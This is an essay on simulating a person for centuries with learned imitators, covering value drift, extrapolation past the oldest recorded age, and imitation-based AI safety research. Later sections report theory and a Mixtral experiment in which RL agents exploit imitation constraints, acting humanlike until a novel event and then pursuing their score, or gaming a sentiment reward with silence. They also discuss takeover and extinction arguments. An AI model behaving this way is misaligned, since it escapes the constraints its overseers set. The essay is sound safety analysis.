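# AI imitations of people run past any recorded human age

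## Running an imitation of a person for centuries

A learned imitator is a model trained to predict what a person, or people in general, would say or do next, and then run to produce that behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out as learned imitators because they are first trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Most imitations are brief, with the model answering a question or playing a character for an hour. But the same program can keep running, and several proposals in AI safety and moral philosophy call for a person, or an idealised copy of one, to think for centuries or even millennia.

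In one hypothetical case, a company trains a model on a 40-year-old researcher's letters, papers, recorded conversations and decisions, then has the model continue her life. The simulated researcher reads, argues with colleagues, keeps a diary and takes on new projects until she has had 300 years of experience. The real woman believed at 40 that a promise to a stranger is as binding as a promise to a friend, but the simulated one at 300 thinks promises to strangers hardly matter. The real woman might have come to the same view if she had lived that long, or the model might have introduced the change.

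### How the imitation works

The model is trained on a record of the researcher's behaviour, written as a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Each o is something she saw or heard, and each a is what she did next, such as typing a word or declining an invitation. The model assigns a probability p(a | h) to each action a she might have taken, where h is everything in the record before that action. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the sum of log p(a | h) over the actions she took as large as possible. This teaches the model to give high probability to what she did.

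The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a simple version of this set-up. A group of people live in a house with a computer. The experimenters show them images, videos and audio files and let them respond at the keyboard. Keystrokes count as actions, and everything between keystrokes counts as observation. From a set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions given what came before), the experimenters pick the most probable one given the data and freeze it. The post is a thought experiment about imitation at its best, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a set of candidates that includes the true policy, and real systems have neither.

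To run the frozen model, the operator has it draw an action from p(a | h), adds that action and the next observation to the history, and repeats the process. A run is one continuous simulation of this kind. During training, the history is the researcher's real past, but after a few simulated decades, most of it is text that the model produced. Someone, or more likely another program, must also make up the observations: two and a half centuries of colleagues, papers and news for the simulated researcher to react to.

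A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, and it can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the simulated researcher writes and says 10,000 words a day, she will produce roughly 950 million words in 260 years, so most of her simulated past would have to be compressed, stored elsewhere or dropped. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a model with frozen weights cannot reproduce how a person keeps learning over long periods. If that is correct, it would be a problem for any run this long.

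Subjective age is the number of years a simulated person has experienced since birth, however fast the computer runs. The simulated researcher begins her run at subjective age 40. She reaches 300 after 2.6 real years at a hundred times human speed, or about three months at a thousand times. The run goes equally far beyond the record at either speed, and its 260 simulated years are six and a half times as long as the life the model learned from.

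A brain emulation, which is so far hypothetical, would simulate the physical workings of a particular brain, and the person's behaviour would follow from them. An imitator is instead trained to predict the behaviour, and the internal machinery it learns may or may not resemble what goes on in the person's brain. The two might be hard to tell apart in an afternoon's conversation. Over centuries they could behave very differently, because an accurate emulation would contain whatever process in the brain turns a person of 40 into a person of 60, while an imitator has that process only to the extent that it could be learned from traces in the training data.

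### The longest human life

Jeanne Calment of Arles lived the longest verified human life, 122 years and 164 days, from 21 February 1875 to 4 August 1997. Nobody else has reached 120. Atwal reports in *Oldest person ever*, written for Guinness World Records, that Calment's birth certificate survived and that she appears in 14 census records.

Not everyone accepts the record. Zak (2019), in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*, argued for reopening the hypothesis that Calment's daughter Yvonne took over her mother's identity in 1934 to avoid financial problems. Yvonne was born in 1898, so if this is right, the woman who died in 1997 was 99. *Centenarian clocks*, a paper on using chemical marks on DNA to check claims of extreme age, keeps 122 years as the human maximum but acknowledges the controversy. An existing sample of Calment's blood might help settle the matter, but the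 terms of the consent she signed have so far prevented its analysis.

The dispute over Calment's record matters very little for a run to 300. If the record stands, about the last 178 years of the simulated life have no human counterpart, and if it falls, a few more years have none. Calment was still quick-witted at 120, by Atwal's account, but she used a wheelchair after breaking her femur shortly before her 115th birthday and was almost fully blind and deaf by the end of her life. The simulated researcher would presumably keep the health of a 40-year-old, so even the limited human data for ages 100 to 122 come from lives quite unlike the researcher's.

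Whatever the model produces at age 300 is therefore extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the data. A thousand-year run, about eight times Calment's lifespan, extrapolates even further, and it is not obvious that there is a right answer for the imitation to match. In the discussion beneath *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter offers the reassurance that an imitator only has to model people in the scenarios they will actually be in. That is reassuring for a week of office work, but much less so here, because no person has ever been in the simulated researcher's situation.

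### Why anyone would want so long a run

Part of the interest is practical, and it starts with short runs. In *Guardian Angel*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) proposes "digital twin" language models, each personalised to emulate a single user instead of acting as the usual assistant. The twins are meant to make knowledge workers more productive and help people protect themselves against manipulation and attack. Once such a twin exists, an obvious next step is to let it work through the night, or for a simulated year.

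*Just Imitate Humans?* considers a more ambitious use of imitations, preventing anyone from building a dangerous artificial general intelligence. They might be able to do this because they could think much faster than humans and there could be very many of them. If a team had a one-week lead over its competitors and ran imitations at 260 times human speed, it could do five years of thinking before the lead ran out.

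None of this requires any copy to grow very old. If a thousand copies of the 40-year-old researcher each work for ten years, they supply ten thousand years of thinking, and none gets past 50. The work can't be divided too finely, because a newcomer needs time to absorb a difficult subject before adding to it. Clever people who had never learned linear algebra would probably not invent it by working one after another for an hour each, even with their predecessors' notes. Each copy may therefore need to work for months or years, but hardly ever for centuries.

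The proposals that do seem to require centuries concern values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI its goal by specifying a procedure for working out what is worth wanting, so that nobody has to write down the answer in advance. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In schemes of this kind, hypothetical people deliberate however they like for as long as they need, so that their views have time to settle, and their eventual conclusion determines the AI's goal.

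A related view in moral philosophy, which *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, holds that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. The essay's author had treated this view as a best guess, but came to doubt that it could supply a privileged and authoritative standard without some strong empirical assumptions. One difficulty the essay raises is indeterminacy. Different ways of idealizing the same person may give different answers, so there has to be some way to choose between them.

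The appeal of longer reflection is easy to see on a small scale. People put off a hard decision until they have slept because they trust their judgment more when they are rested. A year of study with good colleagues and no money worries would be better still. Each step looks like an improvement to the person about to take it. But after the first few steps, the person giving approval is no longer the one who set out, and if her values have changed, so has what she approves of. A long series of steps, each approved in turn, can therefore end somewhere that the person at the start would have found appalling.

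### Solving problems and changing values

These proposals tend not to distinguish between two kinds of "more thinking", solving a specified problem and revising what one cares about. An example of the first is giving ten copies of a mathematician ten theorems, with a subjective week for each, and requiring a proof or a counterexample. An example of the second is asking one copy to think about morality for ten thousand years and then announce what everyone should do.

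Asking an imitated mathematician to work on theorems for a week looks fairly safe, for reasons that have little to do with her character. She has hardly any time to change, her output is narrow, and, most importantly, someone who doesn't trust her at all can check the proof. Asking an imitation to think about morality for ten thousand years has none of these protections. The thinking lasts about 520,000 times as long, the answer could be almost anything, and the only way to judge it is with the same moral judgment that the exercise has been changing. This leaves a lot of room for value drift, a lasting change, for better or worse, in what a person or simulated person cares about or judges right. Most realistic requests fall between these two. Without a good theory of human values, the best available guide is common sense about how long the thinking lasts, what kind of question it concerns,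 and how much the answer is allowed to influence.

A defender of long runs can reply that the simulated people know about drift, so they can spend their first few years working out how to prevent it and only then turn to morality. On this view, the designers should worry first about giving a simulated person company, because someone left to think alone for even a few years would probably go mad.

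The reply has some force, and it improves matters by moving the danger from the ten-thousandth year to the first ten. But it assumes that the people in the simulation will make their discovery before they have changed much themselves, using only what is available to them inside. Researchers outside have rival groups and other institutions to tell them when they have gone wrong. If someone proposed to shut a team of safety researchers in a house for ten years, without visitors or an internet connection, and then act on whatever they concluded, people would object immediately. The same objections apply to a simulation, where the people running the program could also tamper with the moods and tiredness of those inside.

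Companionship might help. One could simulate a small town for a research team of thirty, or preferably a few hundred, that includes friends and family, and limit the stay to a few years. That would probably keep people sane, but it gives up on the very long run rather than making it safe. A defender's best remaining argument is that the outside world changes people's values too, and may soon do so faster and more strangely than a well-designed virtual town would. Nobody knows which kind of drift would be worse, and that is the fair comparison to make.

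A simulated person may also be unable to correct her own drift if it comes from the learned model that imitates her. A simulated researcher might check her convictions, find them intact and say so in her diary, but the same model wrote the diary. If the model has drifted from how the real researcher would think, the simulation's reports about her own thinking may have drifted too, so her self-check could miss the change.

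### Two explanations of a change

There are two possible explanations for the simulated person's changed view of promises to strangers. One is human development. Another two and a half centuries of experience might bring a real person with the same starting character and living conditions to the same view. Perhaps she has outlived so many strangers that their claims on her now seem slight. The other is a model artifact, meaning a change in the simulated person that comes from how the model was built, trained or run, and that the real person would not have undergone in the same conditions. The model may have lost the early memories her original view was based on, or picked up the new attitude from novels about immortals who grow bored.

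The imitation has to be compared with the real person in the same conditions. If solitude would break a real person within a few years, then an imitation that breaks down in solitude is accurate, and whoever designed the conditions is to blame. Human development also doesn't always mean improvement. The discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* includes the worry that people, and hence accurate imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, which would surely include living for three hundred years. A single change can be partly human development and partly model error, with the model exaggerating a tendency that the real woman had.

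The two explanations call for different responses. If the researcher really would have stopped taking her promises seriously, then anyone who planned to rely on her long reflection has learned something about that plan, and must decide whether to accept her later judgement or end the run sooner. If the model produced the change, the run provides no evidence about her, and the training or the memory system needs fixing. The transcript can't show which explanation is right, because a good imitator would give the 300-year-old fluent and moving reasons for her new view in either case.

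## What a correct simulation of a 300-year-old would be

Calling the simulated researcher's new view of promises a model artifact implies that there is a right answer and the model got it wrong. The right answer would be whatever the real woman would value after 300 years of life. But specifying only how long she has lived leaves out most of what would determine her values.

To simulate a 300-year-old correctly, the operator first has to decide how her body ages. If she ages in the ordinary way, she will probably die before 100, and a correct simulation stops there. Simulating her at 300 therefore means changing her biology and specifying how. Even if the operator keeps her brain in the condition of a 30-year-old's, some changes must continue, because a brain in which nothing changes can't learn. The operator would have to stop some changes, such as the death of cells, and allow others, such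 as the shifting connections through which she remembers things.

The operator also has to decide whether her memory has a fixed capacity, so that new experiences eventually crowd out old ones, or can keep growing. She could have company or live alone, in a world that keeps changing or one that stays as it was when the run began. Two options on each of these four questions make sixteen different lives, and smaller choices, such as which books she reads, add many more.

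### One woman in two worlds

In one possible version, her brain stays as it was at 30, her memory grows as needed, and she lives in a town of three thousand people who age as little as she does. The town's laws and customs hardly change. Over two centuries she deals with nearly everyone there many times and remembers all of it. A man she met yesterday may be her neighbour for the next hundred years, and people still bring up a promise that a woman broke in the town's twelfth year. Because nobody there stays a stranger for long, this life could easily strengthen the researcher's original view of promises to strangers.

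In another version her brain also stays at 30, but her memory has a fixed capacity and she lives among people with normal lifespans in a fast-changing world. By the time she is 300, everyone she met before she was 175 is dead. The firms and clubs she made commitments to have dissolved, and she can't remember most of those commitments. She might come to think that a promise lapses once nobody remembers it, and later that promises to people she will soon outlive hardly matter.

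Both stories are fiction, and the real woman might respond differently to either life. But if both are possible, one person with one starting brain can have two correct futures. If both stories are accurate, an imitation that dismisses promises to strangers at 300 is correct for the life among mortals but not for the life in the town, even if it uses the same words.

Smaller differences could also matter. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to her. It is not obvious whether her idealized self should read it. The essay adds that the order in which someone reads and experiences things may affect the values they end up with. Perhaps most orders lead to similar values, but this has not been established.

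The choice of conditions depends on the purpose of the simulation. Someone who wants to know how long-lived people would behave should pick conditions that such people might live in, while someone who wants moral guidance will pick conditions that seem likely to improve a person's judgement. Yudkowsky picks conditions for moral guidance in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Under his proposal, a superintelligent AI would do roughly what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Nobody has lived under those conditions either, but he chose them because people might trust the judgement of someone who had.

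### Faithful change and model error

Once the operator has stated the conditions, a change in the imitation is faithful if the real person, starting as she was and living in those conditions, would have changed that way. Chance also matters, because if she could live the same 260 years twice, missing a train in the first week of the second life might lead her to different friends and opinions. The conditions therefore determine a range of outcomes, some likelier than others, and a faithful imitator would reproduce that range across many runs, since each run shows only one outcome.

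To see how faithful change and error combine, let the weight that the researcher gives to a promise to a friend be 1. At 40 she gives a promise to a stranger the same weight, so v₀ = 1. Let v_C be the average weight that the real woman would give it at 300 in conditions C, and let m be the average weight that the simulated woman gives it over many runs in those conditions. If the imitation was accurate at 40, then

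m − v₀ = (v_C − v₀) + (m − v_C)

The left side is the observed change. On the right, the first bracket is the faithful change and the second is the model error. If the simulated woman ends at 0.2, the observed change is −0.8, which could have come about in any of these ways:

| Faithful change | Model error | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
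| +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the real woman would have become slightly more scrupulous about strangers, and the model reversed the direction of the change. The runs supply only the total, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Running the simulation a thousand times averages out luck, but an error common to every run stays in the average. (A person's values don't really fit on one scale, but using several scales would only repeat the problem on each.)

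A run in which nothing changes is just as hard to interpret. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on Yudkowsky's proposal, imagines training a bigram model on its author's tweets. A bigram model is a table that gives, for each word, the probability of each possible next word. Because each word it produces depends only on the one before, its output after three centuries would have the same statistics as its output after the first day, and the observed change would be zero. If the real person would have moved by −0.3, the model error is +0.3, and the apparent steadiness of character is an artifact of the model.

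In the essay, the example raises the question of how much of a person a model must capture before it contains whatever would have matured in her. A bigram model surely captures too little, and nobody knows whether a large language model captures enough. According to the essay, someone who extrapolates from an inadequate model might get nonsense and be unable to tell it from wisdom.

Whether a change counts as faithful or as an error also depends on what the operator wrote down beforehand. Suppose the simulated researcher loses her early memories because they no longer fit in the model's context window. In the town where memory is supposed to grow, that loss is a model error. If the operator could declare afterwards that the conditions included forgetting, the same loss would count as faithful, and any artifact could be excused the same way. The operator should therefore state the conditions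 before the run, in terms that would make sense for a real person.

The conditions of a simulation can be bad even when they are stated in advance. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* describes an alternative history in which machine-learning researchers believe in astrology. They adjust their simulated world until the planets govern people's lives in it, and a person who lives there for aeons concludes that astrology is true. Her change of belief is faithful, because a real person in such a world would surely reach the same conclusion.

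### Nobody has lived that long

A simulation of a 300-year-old under the conditions an operator states can be correct or incorrect, even though no human has ever reached that age. Many questions have answers before anyone has tested them. A bridge, for example, will collapse under some particular load even if no one has ever put that much weight on it. The absence of 300-year-olds is still a serious problem, because it leaves us without evidence about how they would think.

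The objection is stronger when it concerns whether the 300-year-old is still the same person. Williams's *Decision making under indeterminacy* cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's point that whether a person survives over time can be indeterminate. If the woman at 300 remembers nothing from before age 200, there may be no fact about whether she is still the researcher, and so no fact about what the researcher would value at 300.

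The operator can avoid the question of personal identity by asking what the woman who continued day by day from the researcher would value at 300. That has an answer whether or not she counts as the same person. It is harder to say how much the researcher at 40 should care about this woman's opinions.

### What brains do after a few centuries

If there is an answer, the most natural place to look for it is in how brains work. The researcher's brain at 40 and the conditions of her life would determine how likely she is to come to hold a given view, and an accurate emulation of her brain in those conditions would show the result.

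The most detailed forecast of such a result is in the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy run by "ems", his word for brain emulations. He expects ems to become less flexible as experience adapts them to particular environments, until, within a few subjective centuries, they can no longer compete with younger ems and have to retire. A summary in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives a shorter useful career, perhaps one subjective century.

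If this is right, the researcher at 300 should be set in her ways, and an imitation as willing to change her mind as a 40-year-old would be inaccurate. Hanson also expects older ems to lie less and to be more trusting and conscientious, so if the simulated 300-year-old disregards her promises, that is a reason to doubt the imitation. This evidence is weak, however, because most of the ems he describes are near peak productivity, which he puts at age 50 or more, and the trend may not continue to 300.

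The forecast rests on a hypothesis that Hanson defends in *Why Does Software Rot?*: a system that adapts to one context tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, software, product designs and species. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered the Linux kernel as a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote it to run Unix on 386 PCs. After decades of revision, it runs much of the internet and, Lemire estimates, is thousands of times more flexible than the original.

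Hanson replied that people can change a system's content without disturbing the rest, but not its architecture. Linux could grow so large because its core architecture stayed the same. If the same is true of the researcher, she might go on learning languages and making friends for centuries while the convictions that much else depends on become too hard to revise. Her view of promises could be content or architecture. If it already shapes how she treats students, colleagues and institutions, Hanson's hypothesis suggests that she would keep it.

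Some things seem to adapt without decaying. In a later post, *More than death fear decay*, Hanson acknowledges that generalist species have kept adapting for eons, though their individual members age. He suspects that this required large evolutionary sacrifices, and he still expects that after a few subjective centuries an individual em will need to be replaced with a copy of a fresh scan of a young human.

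A more basic difficulty with applying any of this to a brain held at 30 is that older people's inflexibility could come from ageing or from accumulated experience. A commenter on *Why Does Software Rot?* argues that ordinary ageing and incentives are enough to explain why older scientists resist new theories, since their working memory, energy and health decline and all their expertise is in the old theory. A brain that doesn't age might stay flexible indefinitely if ageing causes most of the resistance, but stopping the ageing won't help if accumulated experience causes it.

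Existing evidence can't easily separate the effects of aging from those of experience. *Research on Human Plasticity in Adulthood* proposes that flexibility increases from childhood to middle adulthood and then declines, but everyone psychologists have studied grew older and gained experience at the same time. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview by Fitch, Hanson puts the odds that the forecast in his book is completely accurate below one in a thousand.

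An emulation could separate the causes, because its operators could stop cells from ageing without changing how the person learns. Their findings would apply to the conditions they chose. An emulation of the researcher in the unchanging town would reveal little about her life among mortals, and nobody could use it to decide which life to ask about.

### Extending a value to new cases

A person may choose some of the ways their values change over three centuries. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that philosophers often take a concept that people apply confidently in familiar cases, then work out how it applies in strange ones. They adjust their intuitions and principles until the two fit. He compares the familiar cases to a model's training data and the strange ones to inputs outside it.

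Some strange cases may have no objectively correct answer. Carlsmith's example is whether existing moral practices, properly extended, permit medical experiments on pigs. People may still care a great deal about how their practices are extended, because one way of extending them is their own, even if they can't say what it is. Carlsmith calls the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection "human-like philosophy". He thinks it plausible that a substantial part of it, especially in ethics, depends on human psychology, and that it may differ from one human to another.

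The researcher would constantly run into strange cases that she had never needed an opinion on at 40. She might wonder whether a promise still binds her when the man she made it to died 150 years ago and left no heirs. She might also find in an archive a promise she doesn't remember making.

Someone who thinks that facts about the brain settle the question can accept nearly all of this. How the researcher would extend her idea of a promise is also a fact about her brain and her circumstances, and an emulation would show her doing it. But the change in her values is hard to measure. Suppose she decides at 300 that a promise lapses once everyone who remembers it has died. One reader will say that her values have changed, and another that she always cared about not letting down people who rely on her and has applied the same value to a new case. The faithful change, v_C − v₀, is large for the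 first reader and zero for the second, and a complete record of her brain wouldn't show which is right. Carlsmith notes that the line between a starting concept and the method of extending it is often unclear.

Carlsmith's account also shows how an imitation could start out perfect and go wrong later. He imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman version of honesty, "schmonesty", which it extends to new cases using a slightly inhuman version of philosophy, "schmilosophy". Such an imitation might agree with the real woman about every promise in an ordinary lifetime and disagree with her only about promises to people who died a century ago. Carlsmith doesn't think that every such difference is dangerous, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest when it matters. But by age 300, unfamiliar cases would make up much of the simulated researcher's life.

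### Faithful changes she would reject

Suppose a life among mortals really would make the researcher careless about promises to strangers. She might be appalled if she saw the transcript at 40. Her reaction would be a good reason not to let her older self make decisions for her, but it wouldn't make the change an artifact of the simulation. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that new attitudes come less from moral progress than people think and more from adapting to new situations. If so, the 300-year-old may simply have adapted to outliving everyone, and have no insight to offer a woman who hasn't. But people are sometimes grateful for changes they would have refused in advance.

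An artifact of the model can be harmless or even welcome. The model might give the simulated researcher a taste for long sentences that the real one would never have acquired, or make her more patient with boring people. Colleagues who consult her may prefer her that way. But the added patience is still an error for anyone using the simulation to learn about the real woman, especially if the same training flaw also made her too ready to excuse broken promises.

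It would therefore be a mistake to keep the changes that the researcher approves of at 40 and dismiss the rest as artifacts, because that would discard faithful changes she dislikes and keep errors that flatter her. According to *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a central idea of Yudkowsky's proposal is that people shouldn't look at the result before deciding whether to act on it, because the wisdom of their future selves may seem alien to them. The essay warns that a bad model would then go unnoticed. It argues that designers need a theory of what in a person can become wise, so that they could check their choices before the run, and that nobody has one yet.

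Even if the forecast were perfect, the researcher would still have to decide whether to adopt the values it predicts. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. She could accept that in 260 years she would stop caring about promises to strangers, and still keep those promises now.

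## Why records of ordinary lives do not determine behaviour at 300

Once an operator has stated the conditions of a run, there is a right answer to what the researcher would be like at 300. The imitator has to reach that answer from records of people who never got to 123. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose psychologists have a questionnaire that scores, from 0 to 100, how readily people excuse a broken promise. The average score at age a might follow a straight line:

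50 + 0.1(a − 20)

Or it might follow a curve that levels off:

50 + 20(1 − e^(−(a − 20)/200))

Both formulas give 50 at age 20 and rise at first by a tenth of a point a year. The line keeps rising at that rate, while the curve slows down and never passes 70.

| Age | Line | Levelling curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 1.1 |
| 122 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 2.2 |
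| 300 | 78.0 | 65.1 | 12.9 |

The researcher's record ends at age 40, where the formulas differ by a tenth of a point. Her answers probably vary by more than that from day to day.

Records of other people can help choose between these two formulas. If individual scores typically fall about 10 points either side of the average, a survey of 1,000 people aged 90 would measure the average to within about 0.3 points, which is precise enough to make the choice. But a third formula could follow the line exactly until age 123 and then stay at 60.3. No survey of people who have lived could distinguish it from the line, and by age 300 the two are almost 18 points apart.

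The third formula looks contrived, since there is no obvious reason for people to stop changing at exactly 123. But the line passes the top of the scale at age 520, so it also has to bend somewhere, and the survey contains no information about where.

### An event that has never happened

The same construction works for any model of a person, however detailed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could predict someone's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the imitator's prior. As the record comes in, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to what the person actually did. Its prediction is the weighted average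 of the programs' predictions. This method, Solomonoff induction, needs more computation than any real machine could do, but it formalises the preference for simple explanations that fit the data.

Suppose a program ν predicts people very well at every age on record. A second program, ν′, checks the person's subjective age and does the same as ν until that age passes 123. After that it does something else, such as counting a promise to a stranger a fifth as much as a promise to a friend. ν′ is longer than ν by some number of bits, Δ, which covers descriptions of the event and the new behaviour and a little code to join them. Before any data arrive, the weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the weight of ν.

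The two programs give the same probability to everything that anyone has done before the age of 123. Each new record multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio stays where it started:

w(ν′ | data) / w(ν | data) = w(ν′) / w(ν) ≥ 2^−Δ

Records of another billion ordinary lives would still not determine how an imitation behaves at 300, because none of those people reached that age. This problem arises only when an event is new for everyone in the data. Turning 41 is new for the researcher, but many people in the records have done it, and their lives are strong evidence against a program in which everyone's values change abruptly at 41.

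If Δ is 20, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. But there could be up to about a million different 20-bit additions, some making the researcher kinder after 123 and others making her crueller, as well as shorter additions that each have more weight. Their combined weight depends on the programming language in which the imitator measures length, and the data have no bearing on that choice.

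### Agents that exploit the gap

Cohen and colleagues were worried about a system that does more than imitate. Developers commonly turn an imitator of human text into a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to score highly on a measure of success. A penalty discourages the resulting agent from behaving too differently from the imitator. The hope is that if people would never do something terrible, an agent that stays close to an imitation of people won't do it either.

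Cohen and colleagues measure the distance between an agent and an imitator by how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the agent was choosing the actions. Their first theorem shows that when an event occurs for the first time, some way of acting from then on gets very nearly the highest available score, by the imitator's own predictions, while staying within a limited distance of the imitator. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the goal and how close to the maximum to aim, so it can be small when the event and goal are simple. It doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator had, or on how decent the people in the data were. An agent could act like a person until the event and then switch to pursuing its score, and most of the resulting distance from the imitator would build up at the start of the switch.

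Lengthening the record does little to use up the simple events, as Proposition 2 in the same work shows. As time passes, the simplest event still to come gets more complicated, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, so more slowly even than the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. The proof uses events of the form "time T is reached", which work because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Birthdays are events of this kind. If people routinely lived to 999, the records would determine what happens at 123 but not at 1,000.

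They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in written conversations and earned a reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator, from which the agent could diverge only by a fixed amount in each conversation. With the larger of the two limits tested, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

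With the smaller allowance, the agent managed this only part of the time, but even that is surprising. The allowance let it make its behaviour, on average, about 22,000 times more likely than under Mixtral alone. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so this simple, unhuman behaviour was apparently much more likely under Mixtral than it is among people. When the conversations were twice as long, with the same total allowance, silence was at least as common.

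The experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument. In the theory, the dangerous behaviour has a short description because it is the best way to earn the score. Silence is simple for other reasons, and Cohen and colleagues say this part remains untested.

### What a plain imitation would do

In the setup described so far, the operator only samples from the model's predictions, and the simulated researcher isn't trying to earn a score. Cohen and colleagues note that simple unhuman behaviours are fairly unlikely to appear this way. For the idealised imitator, a run is equivalent to picking one program at random, in proportion to its weight, and following it for the rest of the simulated life, so a program with a millionth of the total weight would be picked in about one run in a million.

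The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the researcher's values to drift. The underlying argument shows that the prior alone determines how often each of the programs that agree about everyone under 123 will determine her behaviour after that age. If the prior gives the line and the levelling curve equal weight, about half the runs will reach a score near 78 at age 300 and the rest a score near 65. The average will be 71.5, which doesn't match the score from either formula.

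Many runs of the idealised imitator produce a wider range of outcomes than runs of a faithful one would, because the outcomes vary with luck and with differences between programs that the data failed to separate. Someone reading a thousand transcripts would see 300-year-olds who disagree, but couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from chance events in the imitated person's life.

An operator can also easily reintroduce optimisation, for example by starting from a chatbot that has already been through reinforcement learning, or by running the researcher a thousand times and keeping the most impressive transcript. Behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in those runs. If it looks like wisdom, the operator will probably keep that transcript.

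### Whether simplicity is enough

The natural objection is that predictions about unprecedented events are often very good. Astronomers can predict eclipses in the year 2300 because the shortest good account of past eclipses is a theory of how the sun, earth and moon move, and that theory applies to 2300 without any additions. Similarly, the shortest good account of human lives might be a working model of how experience changes a mind. Such a model would also apply past age 123 without additions, and every program that makes an exception there would start with less weight.

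Real neural networks may share some of this preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, treat agents based on Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of the simplicity bias that researchers have found in large networks. If that is a good description, a network is unlikely to predict a sudden change in behaviour at age 123.

I would expect the reply to work against arbitrary exceptions.

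A preference for short descriptions helps less when two simple accounts fit equally well. A curve that levels off needs one more constant than a straight line, so the preference slightly favours the line, which is the wrong answer if people really do level off.

A working model of a mind might also take far more bits to write down than a summary of how people tend to behave at each age. The summary could predict the records almost as well but give no sensible prediction for age 300. Behaviour may also change at ages beyond the records. Suppose that a human brain has room for about 150 years of memories and that something in a person's character changes once it is full. Nobody has lived long enough to show any sign of this, so an imitator that continued smoothly past 150 would be wrong.

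### The argument that a good imitator stays humanlike

Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the theorem, also wrote one of the more confident defences of imitation, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. That would make it a very bad imitator, and training pushes towards good ones.

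Cohen and Hutter answer an objection from David Krueger that resembles the program that changes at 123. Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to account for all its data, and that a model in which people act like humans in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". Their reply is compatible with the theorem. Cumbersome programs have little weight, so a plain imitator rarely follows them, but an agent rewarded for finding them may.

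In the comments on Grilo's (2024) forum post of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but objected to the argument. He wrote that humans have never taken total control because they weren't able to, which reveals little about what they would do if they could, and that there is "zero data" on that question. Grilo replied that he was still pretty confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction, partly because people seek power to be praised, and there would be nobody left to praise them. Barnett was pretty confident too, but argued that confidence in an extrapolation is much weaker support than thousands of years of direct evidence.

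The objection carries over to age. People can't live to 300, so the absence of bored or ruthless 300-year-olds from history is no evidence that long life leaves people's values intact. Grilo's reply carries over less well. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, so it is fairly safe to predict that someone in a strange situation would oppose it too. People disagree much more about promises to strangers, and plenty of 40-year-olds already take them lightly. A simulated researcher who took them lightly at 300 would seem perfectly human, and Cohen and Hutter's argument gives no reason to think that she had changed as the real woman would.

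### An imitator that asks for help

A more cautious imitator could ask the person whenever the data don't determine what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps learning from the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and drops any whose weight is less than a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

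Suppose two models remain, and both predict whether the researcher will keep a promise to a stranger. At 40, both give a 90% chance that she keeps it and a 10% chance that she breaks it, so the imitator never needs to ask for help. At 300, one model still gives 90% and 10%, while the other gives 30% and 70%. The lower figures are now 30% for keeping the promise and 10% for breaking it, which add up to 40%, so the imitator asks for help the other 60% of the time.

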